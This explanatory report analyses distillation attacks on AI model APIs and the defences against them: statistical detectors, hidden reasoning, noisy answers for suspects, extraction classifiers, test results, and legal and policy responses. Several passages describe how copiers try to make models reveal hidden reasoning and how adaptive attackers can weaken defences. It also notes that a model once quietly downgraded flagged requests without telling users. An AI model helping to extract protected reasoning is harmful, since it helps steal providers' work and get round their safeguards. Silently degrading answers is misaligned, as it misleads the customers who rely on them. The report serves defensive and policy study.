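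Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, examine a stream of questions that may come from many customers at once. Their software converts each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares a window of 1,500 incoming questions with equally large batches of past legitimate questions.

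The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For an honest batch X and an incoming window Y, its square is

MMD² = average similarity within X + average similarity within Y − 2 × average similarity between X and Y

If both groups contain the same kind of question, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If instead honest questions have an average similarity of 0.3 to each other, a copier's questions 0.6, and the two groups only 0.2 to one another, the result is 0.3 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.5.

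The software sets its alarm threshold by comparing honest batches with each other many times and choosing the level that 95 percent of the results stay below. It needs no examples of copying, which is useful because a provider seldom knows how the next copier will write prompts. It scores each incoming window against 20 honest batches and averages the results, which makes the score steadier. This is probably why only 0.3 percent of honest windows caused a false alarm, rather than the about 5 percent expected from the threshold alone.

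Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on fourteen pairings of copiers' questions with honest ones. The copiers' questions came from four published copying methods and included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. The honest questions came from chat logs and standard research datasets. The researchers also adapted six older detectors, including PRADA, to the same conditions.

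| Copier's share of the window | Windows flagged by the MMD detector | Windows flagged by adapted PRADA |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 77.8% |
| 50% | 100% | 66.3% |
| 25% | 100% | 58.2% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% |
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 7.3% |

The comparison puts PRADA at a disadvantage because it was designed for images and single customers. Another older method caught 70.5 percent of attack windows, more than MMD did at the 5 percent level, but it also flagged 14.2 percent of honest windows.

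The drop at the bottom of the table follows from the formula. If the copier's questions make up a share s of the window, the expected MMD² is s² times its value for a window containing only the copier's questions. At 5 percent, it is 1/400 of that value, so the 0.5 in the example above becomes 0.00125. At 1 percent, it is 1/10,000 of that value.

Real campaigns make up a smaller share of traffic than that. At the peak of the July campaign against OpenAI, the operators sent about 8,000 requests a day. If OpenAI handled 10 million requests a day, which is a guess and may be far too low, those requests would have been 0.08 percent of its traffic. For the test to work, a provider would have to divide its traffic into smaller groups, for instance by linking accounts that share a payment method or network. Moonshot's relay sent an average of 56 requests per account in ten days. At that rate, one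 account would take almost nine months to fill a window, while 27 linked accounts would fill it in ten days.

The detector might still miss that relay, because most of the relay's questions came from real people who wanted the answers. The detector looks for unusual questions, which honest customers can also send. A hospital that uses a model only to check drug interactions, for example, sends very different questions from the average customer. The honest questions in each test also came from a stable source, while a provider's traffic changes with new products and exam seasons.

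An alarm is a reason to investigate a group of accounts, but a weak reason to ban them. A million honest requests fill about 667 windows of 1,500 requests each. At a false alarm rate of 0.3 percent, about two of those windows would set off an alarm, which would put 3,000 honest requests under suspicion. The alarm also wouldn't show which customer had caused it.

### Making each reply worth less

Providers decide what the API returns, so they can limit what a copier gains even without knowing who the copier is. They hide the model's reasoning mainly to limit this gain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, counts distillation from reasoning among the most urgent forms of copying.

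Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning. According to Anthropic, customers can get a summary, but many models return an empty field by default. Customers pay the same price whether they get the summary or the empty field.

Hiding a model's reasoning protects some skills more than others. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) found that removing the reasoning from the training data cut a student model's score in mathematics from 67.8 percent to 31.4 percent but did not affect its coding. One likely explanation is that the final answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while a finished program contains most of what the student needs to learn. This limitation matters to providers because coding was among the main targets of several copying campaigns.

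Hiding the reasoning also hurts honest customers. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, a post on his developer blog, O'Shei (2026) objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an agent is doing. He concedes that a model's written reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong and may let somebody stop it before it destroys something.

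This is a serious objection for a company that lets agents work unsupervised. A summary helps, but the provider's software controls what goes into it. Anthropic suggests asking Claude for a short explanation, the evidence for a result or a list of the actions it took. The list is the most useful for investigating a mistake because the company can check it against its own records, unlike an explanation.

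Providers also withhold token probabilities. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model may give "Canberra" a probability of 90 percent, "Sydney" 7 percent and "Melbourne" 2 percent. A student model trained on these probabilities learns the right answer and also which wrong answers the teacher model rates as plausible, so it needs fewer examples than one trained on the word alone, as Wang and colleagues explain. Some APIs still return probabilities for the few most likely tokens. Where providers withhold them, developers have lost a convenient way to estimate how sure a model is.

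### Worse answers for suspects

A provider can also apply its countermeasures only to accounts it suspects. Wang and colleagues designed Caliber, which adds noise to an API's scores, for this purpose. Suspected users keep their accounts but get noisy scores, while everyone else gets the normal ones. The provider chooses how much of the model's accuracy a suspect should get, say 80 percent, and a formula gives the noise needed. Across more than thirty combinations of models and datasets, the formula's average error was between 0.6 and 1.4 percent when fitted to each model separately.

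One argument for degrading the answers given to flagged accounts, instead of banning them, is that a provider can then risk flagging more accounts, since a mistake only makes some answers worse. But an honest customer may unknowingly build a product on the damaged scores, whereas a banned customer would at least know that something had happened.

Customers have already objected to quiet changes of this kind. Claude Fable 5 at first downgraded certain flagged requests about developing frontier language models, including work that could produce a competitor to Claude, without telling the user. After criticism, Anthropic kept the restriction but told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to the older Opus 4.8, and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. This was fairer to customers, but it also shows copiers which requests Anthropic has recognized.

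Altering answers, as antidistillation sampling does, works less well against a copier who adapts. In experiments in *The Distillation Game*, student models that concentrated on the most valuable examples recovered substantially more skill in mathematics than passive students did. The paper also describes a defence that needs less computation, in which a stand-in student model helps write each answer by steering the teacher away from the text that would teach a copier most. Defences that need more computation lost much of their advantage over this one when students adapted. A provider that tests answer-altering defences only against passive students will therefore overestimate how well they work.

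### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) focuses on reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes work on controls on how reasoning data moves between accounts, a two-stage classifier, and penalties for persistent abusers.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic gives customers' software the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks. The summer's campaigns tried to get Claude to write out the contents of these blocks in new conversations. Blocks from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 now work only in the account that produced them or a linked account, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

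The API also returns an error if a customer on one of the affected models and accounts edits the instructions, tools or messages that came before a block. On Fable 5.1, Anthropic enforces this check for new accounts, according to its *Preserved thinking*. Starting with new accounts makes sense because an operator who loses accounts to bans must keep opening new ones.

Together, these rules stop a copier from collecting blocks in thousands of accounts and working on them elsewhere. Each account has to make its own suspicious requests, so the provider can ban every account that takes part.

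Some legitimate software also breaks the rules. A developer may delete old messages from a long conversation to save money, or correct an instruction halfway through. The developer can tell the API to drop the affected reasoning block and every later one. The request succeeds, and Anthropic doesn't charge for the dropped blocks, but Claude has to continue without that reasoning. For most programs this is a minor problem that the developer fixes once.

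The classifier looks for attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning. In a typical two-stage design, a lightweight model checks every request and a more careful one checks only those the first flags. If the first wrongly flags 2 percent of honest requests and the second clears 95 percent of those, 0.1 percent remain blocked, and the second model runs on a small part of the traffic. Anthropic says its rate is below 0.1 percent. It describes the system as "roughly as robust" as its protections against helping somebody build a bioweapon, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

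Anthropic responds to persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. These caps are much more effective than those in the standard terms because they apply only to suspects, so Anthropic can set them far below what an ordinary customer would accept. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, and says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

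### What a fall of 90 to 99 percent leaves

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that the new methods cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times reports more specifically that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

The two ends of that range would affect a copier very differently. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. If reasoning tokens fell in proportion to exchanges, a 90 percent cut would leave about 15 million exchanges, more than the 13 million in MiniMax's whole campaign. A 99 percent cut would leave 1.5 million, still nearly twice the 800,000 worked solutions that DeepSeek used to distil its own model. That would be a severe setback for somebody who wants to copy a model's reasoning in general, but it might not stop somebody who needs a few thousand good examples of one skill.

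Anthropic made the measurement itself, and the figure can include only extraction that it noticed or estimated. The number would fall if copiers gave up, but also if some of them found a method the classifier doesn't recognize or switched to collecting ordinary answers. The large revenue that Anthropic says it refused is some evidence that it blocked real campaigns, since a company has little reason to turn away paying customers for show, but that figure is also self-reported.

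The larger gap in protecting a model's reasoning is that copiers can still use its ordinary answers. A copier who uses Claude to grade a student model's work needs only the score, and one who wants finished programs needs only the programs. Jiang's result suggests that for coding, copiers may lose very little without the reasoning.

### OpenAI's test of its own protections

On 20 November 2026, two months after it described the July campaign, OpenAI published results from tests in which automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning a model had produced for an earlier prompt. Their average success rate was 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning the model was producing in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, according to Asianet Newsable.

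OpenAI combined several changes, so the test can't show how much each one contributed. It trained the models to resist and added classifiers for requests and answers. O'Shei explains that OpenAI also checks what a model sends to a customer's tools, since reasoning could leak out that way. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that came after it. Anthropic returns an error by default in that case, which is more annoying but makes the lost reasoning harder to overlook.

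Because the success rate fell from 54.0 to 0.2 percent, each success now takes 270 times as many requests, which makes volume limits useful again. If each attack took one request, the 16,000 requests of the July spike would have produced 8,640 successes at the old rate and 32 at the new one. A copier who wanted as many examples as DeepSeek used would need 400 million requests, more than twice the largest reported campaign, instead of about 1.5 million. For a narrow skill that takes 1,000 examples, the copier would need 500,000 requests, which an operator with thousands of accounts could still send.

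These calculations assume that the rate stays at 0.2 percent for somebody who keeps trying. OpenAI's test was better than a fixed list of attacks, because the attackers adapted their methods to the system's replies and, according to OKDIARIO, OpenAI used six different attacking models. But 0.2 percent is an average, and it would be the same if five of the six models had never succeeded and one had succeeded 1.2 percent of the time. A real copier would then use the successful model's method. An AI laboratory with a budget can also have people work on the problem for months.

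Outside researchers found flaws in how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google protected their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware reported that the researchers' attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the report. The companies had not fixed those flaws on their own, so a good result in an internal test doesn't rule out other flaws.

The new rates also apply only to the new models. According to OKDIARIO, OpenAI said it was bringing some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. Until it finishes, a copier can use that older model, just as Zhipu moved to models it thought were less protected.

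OpenAI also acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. That number is a weak measure of success because operators can replace lost accounts, and can do so cheaply unless identity checks raise the price of a new one.

### What a wrong block costs

Anthropic says its false positive rate is below 0.1 percent, which means it wrongly blocks fewer than 1,000 of every million honest requests. Whether that is a small number depends partly on how rare copying is. The table assumes a rate of exactly 0.1 percent and a classifier that catches 95 percent of attempts. The 95 percent figure is invented.

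| Extraction attempts per million requests | Attempts blocked | Honest requests blocked | Honest share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |

If one in 10,000 requests is an extraction attempt, a classifier that wrongly blocks only 0.1 percent of honest requests will still block mostly honest customers. A single block is therefore poor evidence against an account.

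At an error rate of up to 0.1 percent, a firm that sends 144,000 requests a week could have up to 144 of them wrongly blocked. An agent that needs 200 requests to finish a task would have up to an 18 percent chance of at least one wrong block if the errors fell at random, but they almost certainly don't. A request for a translation will hardly ever look like copying, while a developer investigating an agent's mistake may ask about its reasoning all day. Most customers would then see no wrong blocks, and a few would have far more than 0.1 percent of their requests blocked.

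Anthropic recommends no other model for requests refused as reasoning extraction, so it tells customers to change the wording instead of trying again. If that fails, they can contact support and quote the request ID. An agent running overnight may simply stop if no one is there to do this.

Anthropic also charges for some refusals made before the model has written anything. Its documentation lists three categories, which cover biology, the development of frontier language models and the extraction of reasoning. The company says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose categories where it measured few false positives as of September 2026.

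The charge for wrongly blocked requests hardly matters to an honest firm. Fable 5.2's fast mode costs $16 per million input tokens. If the firm's requests averaged 10,000 input tokens, 144 wrongly blocked requests a week would cost it about $23, out of a weekly input bill of about $23,000. The interruption would cost more than that in staff time. Refunding confirmed mistakes would be cheap for Anthropic and would remove the unfairness of charging for them.

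The effect on a copier depends on the success rate. Suppose that each attempt uses 1,000 input tokens at the same price and that one in 500 succeeds, as in OpenAI's test. The copier then pays about $8 for each piece of reasoning, compared with about three cents at the old success rate. A thousand pieces would cost $8,000, and 800,000 would cost $6.4 million. Charging for blocked requests is a substantial obstacle to broad copying but a small expense for someone trying to copy one narrow skill.

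Charging for refused requests does not deter a thief with a stolen key, because the key's owner gets the bill. Ines Varga's firm could pay for hundreds of refused requests it never sent. The charges would at least give the firm a reason to check its invoice, which might be the first sign that somebody else has its key.

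## Can one provider enforce these limits alone?

The protections that Anthropic and OpenAI added in late 2026 cover only their own models. OpenAI had argued in a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China that no company can solve the problem of copying by strengthening its own defences, because copiers will turn to the least protected provider. It also said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for getting around its controls, according to Taipei Times (2026).

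### The least protected provider

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story published in The Business Times nine months later, provided evidence for OpenAI's argument. An unnamed person familiar with Moonshot said that the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because it was getting harder to collect training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The American security agencies had already listed several Gemini models among Moonshot's targets in September, so Moonshot may already have been distilling Google's models and only shifted more of its effort to them.

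The same person said that Google's and Meta's latest releases had made them attractive sources of training data. A copier has no reason to move to a badly protected model that lacks the skills he wants. At the prices assumed earlier, a piece of protected reasoning that once cost three cents to extract now costs about $8. If another company's model offers reasoning for three cents, the copier will keep paying $8 only for skills the cheaper model lacks.

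Copiers also use several providers at once. The NSA, CISA and FBI said that Chinese companies try to take the best features of each American model, and the models they list for Moonshot include image models from Google and coding models from OpenAI and xAI. A provider acting alone can therefore protect an ability only while no other provider's model matches it. That may not be long, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Claude Mythos Preview on many cyber tests.

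OpenAI's argument applies more strongly to ordinary misuse. Someone who writes fraudulent emails doesn't need the best model and can use any that is good enough, including an open-weight model run at home. One company's restrictions matter most for the few harmful tasks that only its newest model can do.

Honest customers can leave too. Toner told the Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. If one provider keeps refusing Ines Varga's security tests, she can open an account with a competitor the same afternoon. A provider that tightens its rules alone may lose her business while the abusers carry on elsewhere, so it has good reason to want its rivals to tighten theirs at the same time.

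### Access through other companies

A provider's models also reach customers through companies it doesn't control. The table shows what each kind of intermediary would have to do for the provider to recognize someone who is copying its models.

| Route | What the model's owner usually sees | What the intermediary would have to check or share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Total use, and less about each customer | The customer's owner and country, and accounts that behave like part of a campaign |
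| Aggregator | One very large customer | A stable code for each end user, and a list of users it has banned |
| Approved reseller | The reseller's account | Who its customers are and whether they resell in turn |
| Grey-market reseller | Many ordinary-looking accounts | It won't cooperate, so the owner has to find the accounts |

Cloud platforms are probably the most useful of these, because they have their customers' contracts and billing records. They can also notice suspicious use themselves, as Microsoft did with DeepSeek's alleged harvesting in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). But some businesses buy models through a cloud platform to keep their prompts from the model's developer, so a platform that shared everything with the developer would lose those customers.

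The companies could share less than the full text of prompts. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, CNAS has suggested sharing account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same code, so two companies can tell that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. This would work well against software that adds one fixed instruction to every request, as Alibaba's did, if the companies hashed the instruction separately. But changing a single word changes the whole code, so an operator who varied the wording would avoid detection.

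The agencies also suggested patterns that a company can look for without reading prompts, such as accounts that run day and night or whose identifying details suddenly change, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies also want stronger identity checks, and said that providers could send suspected copiers to a less capable model without telling them. Doing that to an aggregator's account would also give worse answers to all its honest customers, who would not know which company was responsible.

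### What rivals tell one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta are now members. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the forum to share information to help them detect adversarial distillation.

The exchange has been narrow. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He blamed US antitrust law. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not a member, and neither is any startup, so a copier shut out by every member could still try other American models.

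Antitrust law probably allows most of the information sharing that the companies need for detection. If one company tells another that a certain payment card has paid for 500 fraudulent accounts, each can still decide for itself what to do about the card. According to Just Security, courts would probably accept narrow exchanges of this kind, but only after examining each case, and company lawyers dislike that uncertainty. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) added to the uncertainty by withdrawing their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

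An agreement to delay new models is legally much riskier. Suppose Anthropic limits a new model to trusted partners for three months while OpenAI sells a comparable one to everybody. Copiers can learn from OpenAI's model, so Anthropic gives up three months of sales for very little. The delay would work if both companies waited, but cartels also agree to hold back products, and courts may condemn such an agreement between competitors without considering its benefits.

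On 23 July 2026, two senators and two representatives, from both parties, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information, help one another or coordinate delays to address listed AI security risks. These risks include distillation by a company from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran if it seriously threatens national security. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay and prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce the listed risks.

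The analysis in Just Security comes from people with a stake in the bill, because their institute advised its sponsors. They acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating, which an exemption from antitrust law would not change. They cite as a precedent a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks. That law passed 20 months after the government first issued guidance, and a laboratory that replaces its models every six months would go through three of them in that time.

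### The White House memorandum and the bill in Congress

In the April 2026 memorandum accusing mostly Chinese actors of industrial-scale distillation, Michael Kratsios also promised government action, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The government would give American AI companies information about the copiers and their tactics, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

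The September advisory partly kept the promise to share information. The memorandum imposed no penalties, and a column in Lawfare doubted that it would leave China's laboratories "shaking in their boots".

A bill to penalize companies that copy American models, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, was introduced in Congress on 15 April as H.R. 8283, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. It would give the government 180 days to identify these companies and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. The government would publish the companies' names, and a committee of officials would then vote on whether to put them on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods and technology. The president could also freeze their property under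 emergency economic powers.

Entity listing would add little to the terms of a provider such as Anthropic, which already refuses to serve these laboratories. It would matter more to cloud platforms and API intermediaries, which would have to screen their customers for listed companies and some of their affiliates. Industry groups objected to this burden on cloud platforms, and a Just Security writer who supports sanctions called the concern legitimate. He also warned that freezing the laboratories' property would create legal problems for American firms whose products run on Chinese open-weight models.

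The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, but the full House does not seem to have voted on it since. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. In early December, congressional leaders approved adding three other measures to the defence bill, all about chips and chipmaking machines, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

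The administration could put the laboratories on the Entity List without a new law, and it came close with DeepSeek. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of several government departments had approved the listing, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A Chinese laboratory could reasonably conclude that its risk of sanctions depends more on trade talks than on how many fraudulent accounts it uses.

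A narrower proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the standards agency NIST and the industry jointly define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one. Its sponsors introduced it on 22 October, and it sets no deadline for the standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. A shared definition would be useful because companies can't easily compare figures on distillation while each decides for itself what to count.

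### Who rents the computers

A cloud company can also check who rents its computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report some of those who trained very large models. The department did not finish the rule before the Biden administration ended.

The Trump administration has concentrated on data centres abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires some of them to get a licence before providing large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, even if the data centres already own the chips. The threshold is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing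 could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department require licences for remote use of controlled equipment that could threaten national security, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

To comply, a data centre in Malaysia would need to know where its customer's headquarters are, which is difficult if the customer is a shell company in Singapore. An AI model provider has the same problem, but with more and smaller customers to investigate.

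These checks affect copying only indirectly. Copiers need almost no computing power to collect answers, and training a student model on those answers may fall below the threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on rented computers would mainly hurt the pretraining of flagship models. He expects protection against distillation to have an effect sooner because it affects post-training, the later stage that refines particular skills.

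### What the law already forbids

No American court seems to have decided whether distilling a model through its API is unlawful. The providers' simplest claim is breach of contract, since their terms forbid using outputs to replicate a leading model without permission, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. But a provider has to show who accepted those terms, and a laboratory that bought transcripts of other people's conversations from a data vendor may never have done so. Even a provider that won in an American court would have trouble collecting the money in China.

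Copyright gives providers little help against the copying of model outputs. American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a computer-generated picture. A model writes its own answers, and OpenAI's terms give the customer whatever rights OpenAI might have in them. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in 2024 that this also weakens the terms of service, because there is little property for them to protect. That year a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected and sold X users' public posts. The judge held that X was using other laws to control copying that copyright law did not let it control. The ruling may not extend to distillation through a paid API, because a paid API is different from a public website.

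Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. People may work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, but they may not get it by misrepresentation. Providers sell their models' ordinary answers, so those answers can hardly be secret. The models' hidden reasoning is a much better candidate for protection because providers encrypt it and never sell it. Operators who used fake names to extract it would also have trouble claiming they obtained it honestly.

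In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court considered a bot that had collected millions of insurance quotes from a website. Anyone could look up a single quote for free, but the court held that taking so many could still amount to stealing the trade secret database behind them. This is probably the closest ruling to a case of model copying, although a student model learns to imitate its teacher rather than reconstruct a stored table.

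Using stolen cards and keys is a crime whatever the thief does with the answers. A copier who pays full price under a false name might argue that he took nothing, but in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) the Supreme Court held that lying to get a deal can be fraud even if the liar doesn't intend to cause a financial loss. A Republican report from the House Select Committee on China recommended sending distillation cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. Most of the people named in those cases would be in China, and prosecutors would have to charge individuals using account records that the providers have so far kept private.

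### Safety, theft and market share

In its February memo, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work. Providers also warn that copies without safeguards are dangerous.

One objection to a broad law against distillation is that distillation is ordinary practice. In an open letter on open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate ways of developing models with misappropriation. Microsoft helped found the Frontier Model Forum, so it takes the copying campaigns seriously. An early example of distillation was Alpaca, which a Stanford group made in 2023 by training a Meta model on about 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. The group restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms banned its use for competing models. A broad law could endanger work like this, even though Alpaca involved no false identities.

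The agencies' advisory is open to the same criticism. Its list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download and adapt. Moonshot needed no fraudulent account to use it, so its presence on the list is not evidence of misconduct. Most of the other models listed are available only through a company's servers.

The providers' own training data, the basis for the charge of hypocrisy, has already been challenged in court. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was fair use, which does not require the authors' permission, but that building a library from pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. If courts treated distillation the same way, learning from a model's answers might be lawful, but using fake accounts to get them might not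 be. Providers would not welcome that result, since a rival that bought answers honestly could then train on them, subject only to the contract.

The complaint that limits protect market position is harder to dismiss. The providers' terms ban competitors from using outputs to build rival models, even if the rival is careful about safety. In 2024 OpenAI launched a service for distilling its large models into its smaller ones, which customers run on OpenAI's servers. This keeps the smaller models under OpenAI's safeguards and the customers paying OpenAI. If safety were the only concern, a provider could license distillation to a rival that proved it would preserve the safeguards. But such a license would be hard to police, and a company whose business depends on having a better model has little reason to offer one. The commercial motive is real, but it doesn't make the safety argument false,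 as GLM-5.3's weak safeguards show.

The harm from copying depends on how much it helps the copier. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* reported that American authorities estimate copying costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in lost revenue. Such an estimate depends on which users of the copies would otherwise have bought the original. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it loses no revenue when a programmer in Beijing uses a Chinese copy, unless the programmer would have bought Claude through a reseller.

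Estimates of distillation's effect on progress are no firmer. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped to cut this lead to four to six months. He did not separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering or published research. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios has argued that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities and that the companies relying on them may struggle as detection improves. Just Security found no public evidence of how central distillation is to any one laboratory.

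The stronger protections of late 2026 offer a rough test of whether a laboratory depends on copying, since one that does should slow down when copying gets harder. A person familiar with Z.ai's plans told Reuters that better safeguards were part of the reason its next flagship, GLM-5.5, had missed its November release. Another person said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot. Both spoke anonymously, and a company that is running late may find it convenient to blame foreign restrictions. The rule on overseas computing also took effect in November, which will make it harder to tell what caused any later delay.

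On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, Z.ai can still make progress even though American models are now harder to copy. However, it may have collected some of the training data before the new protections arrived.
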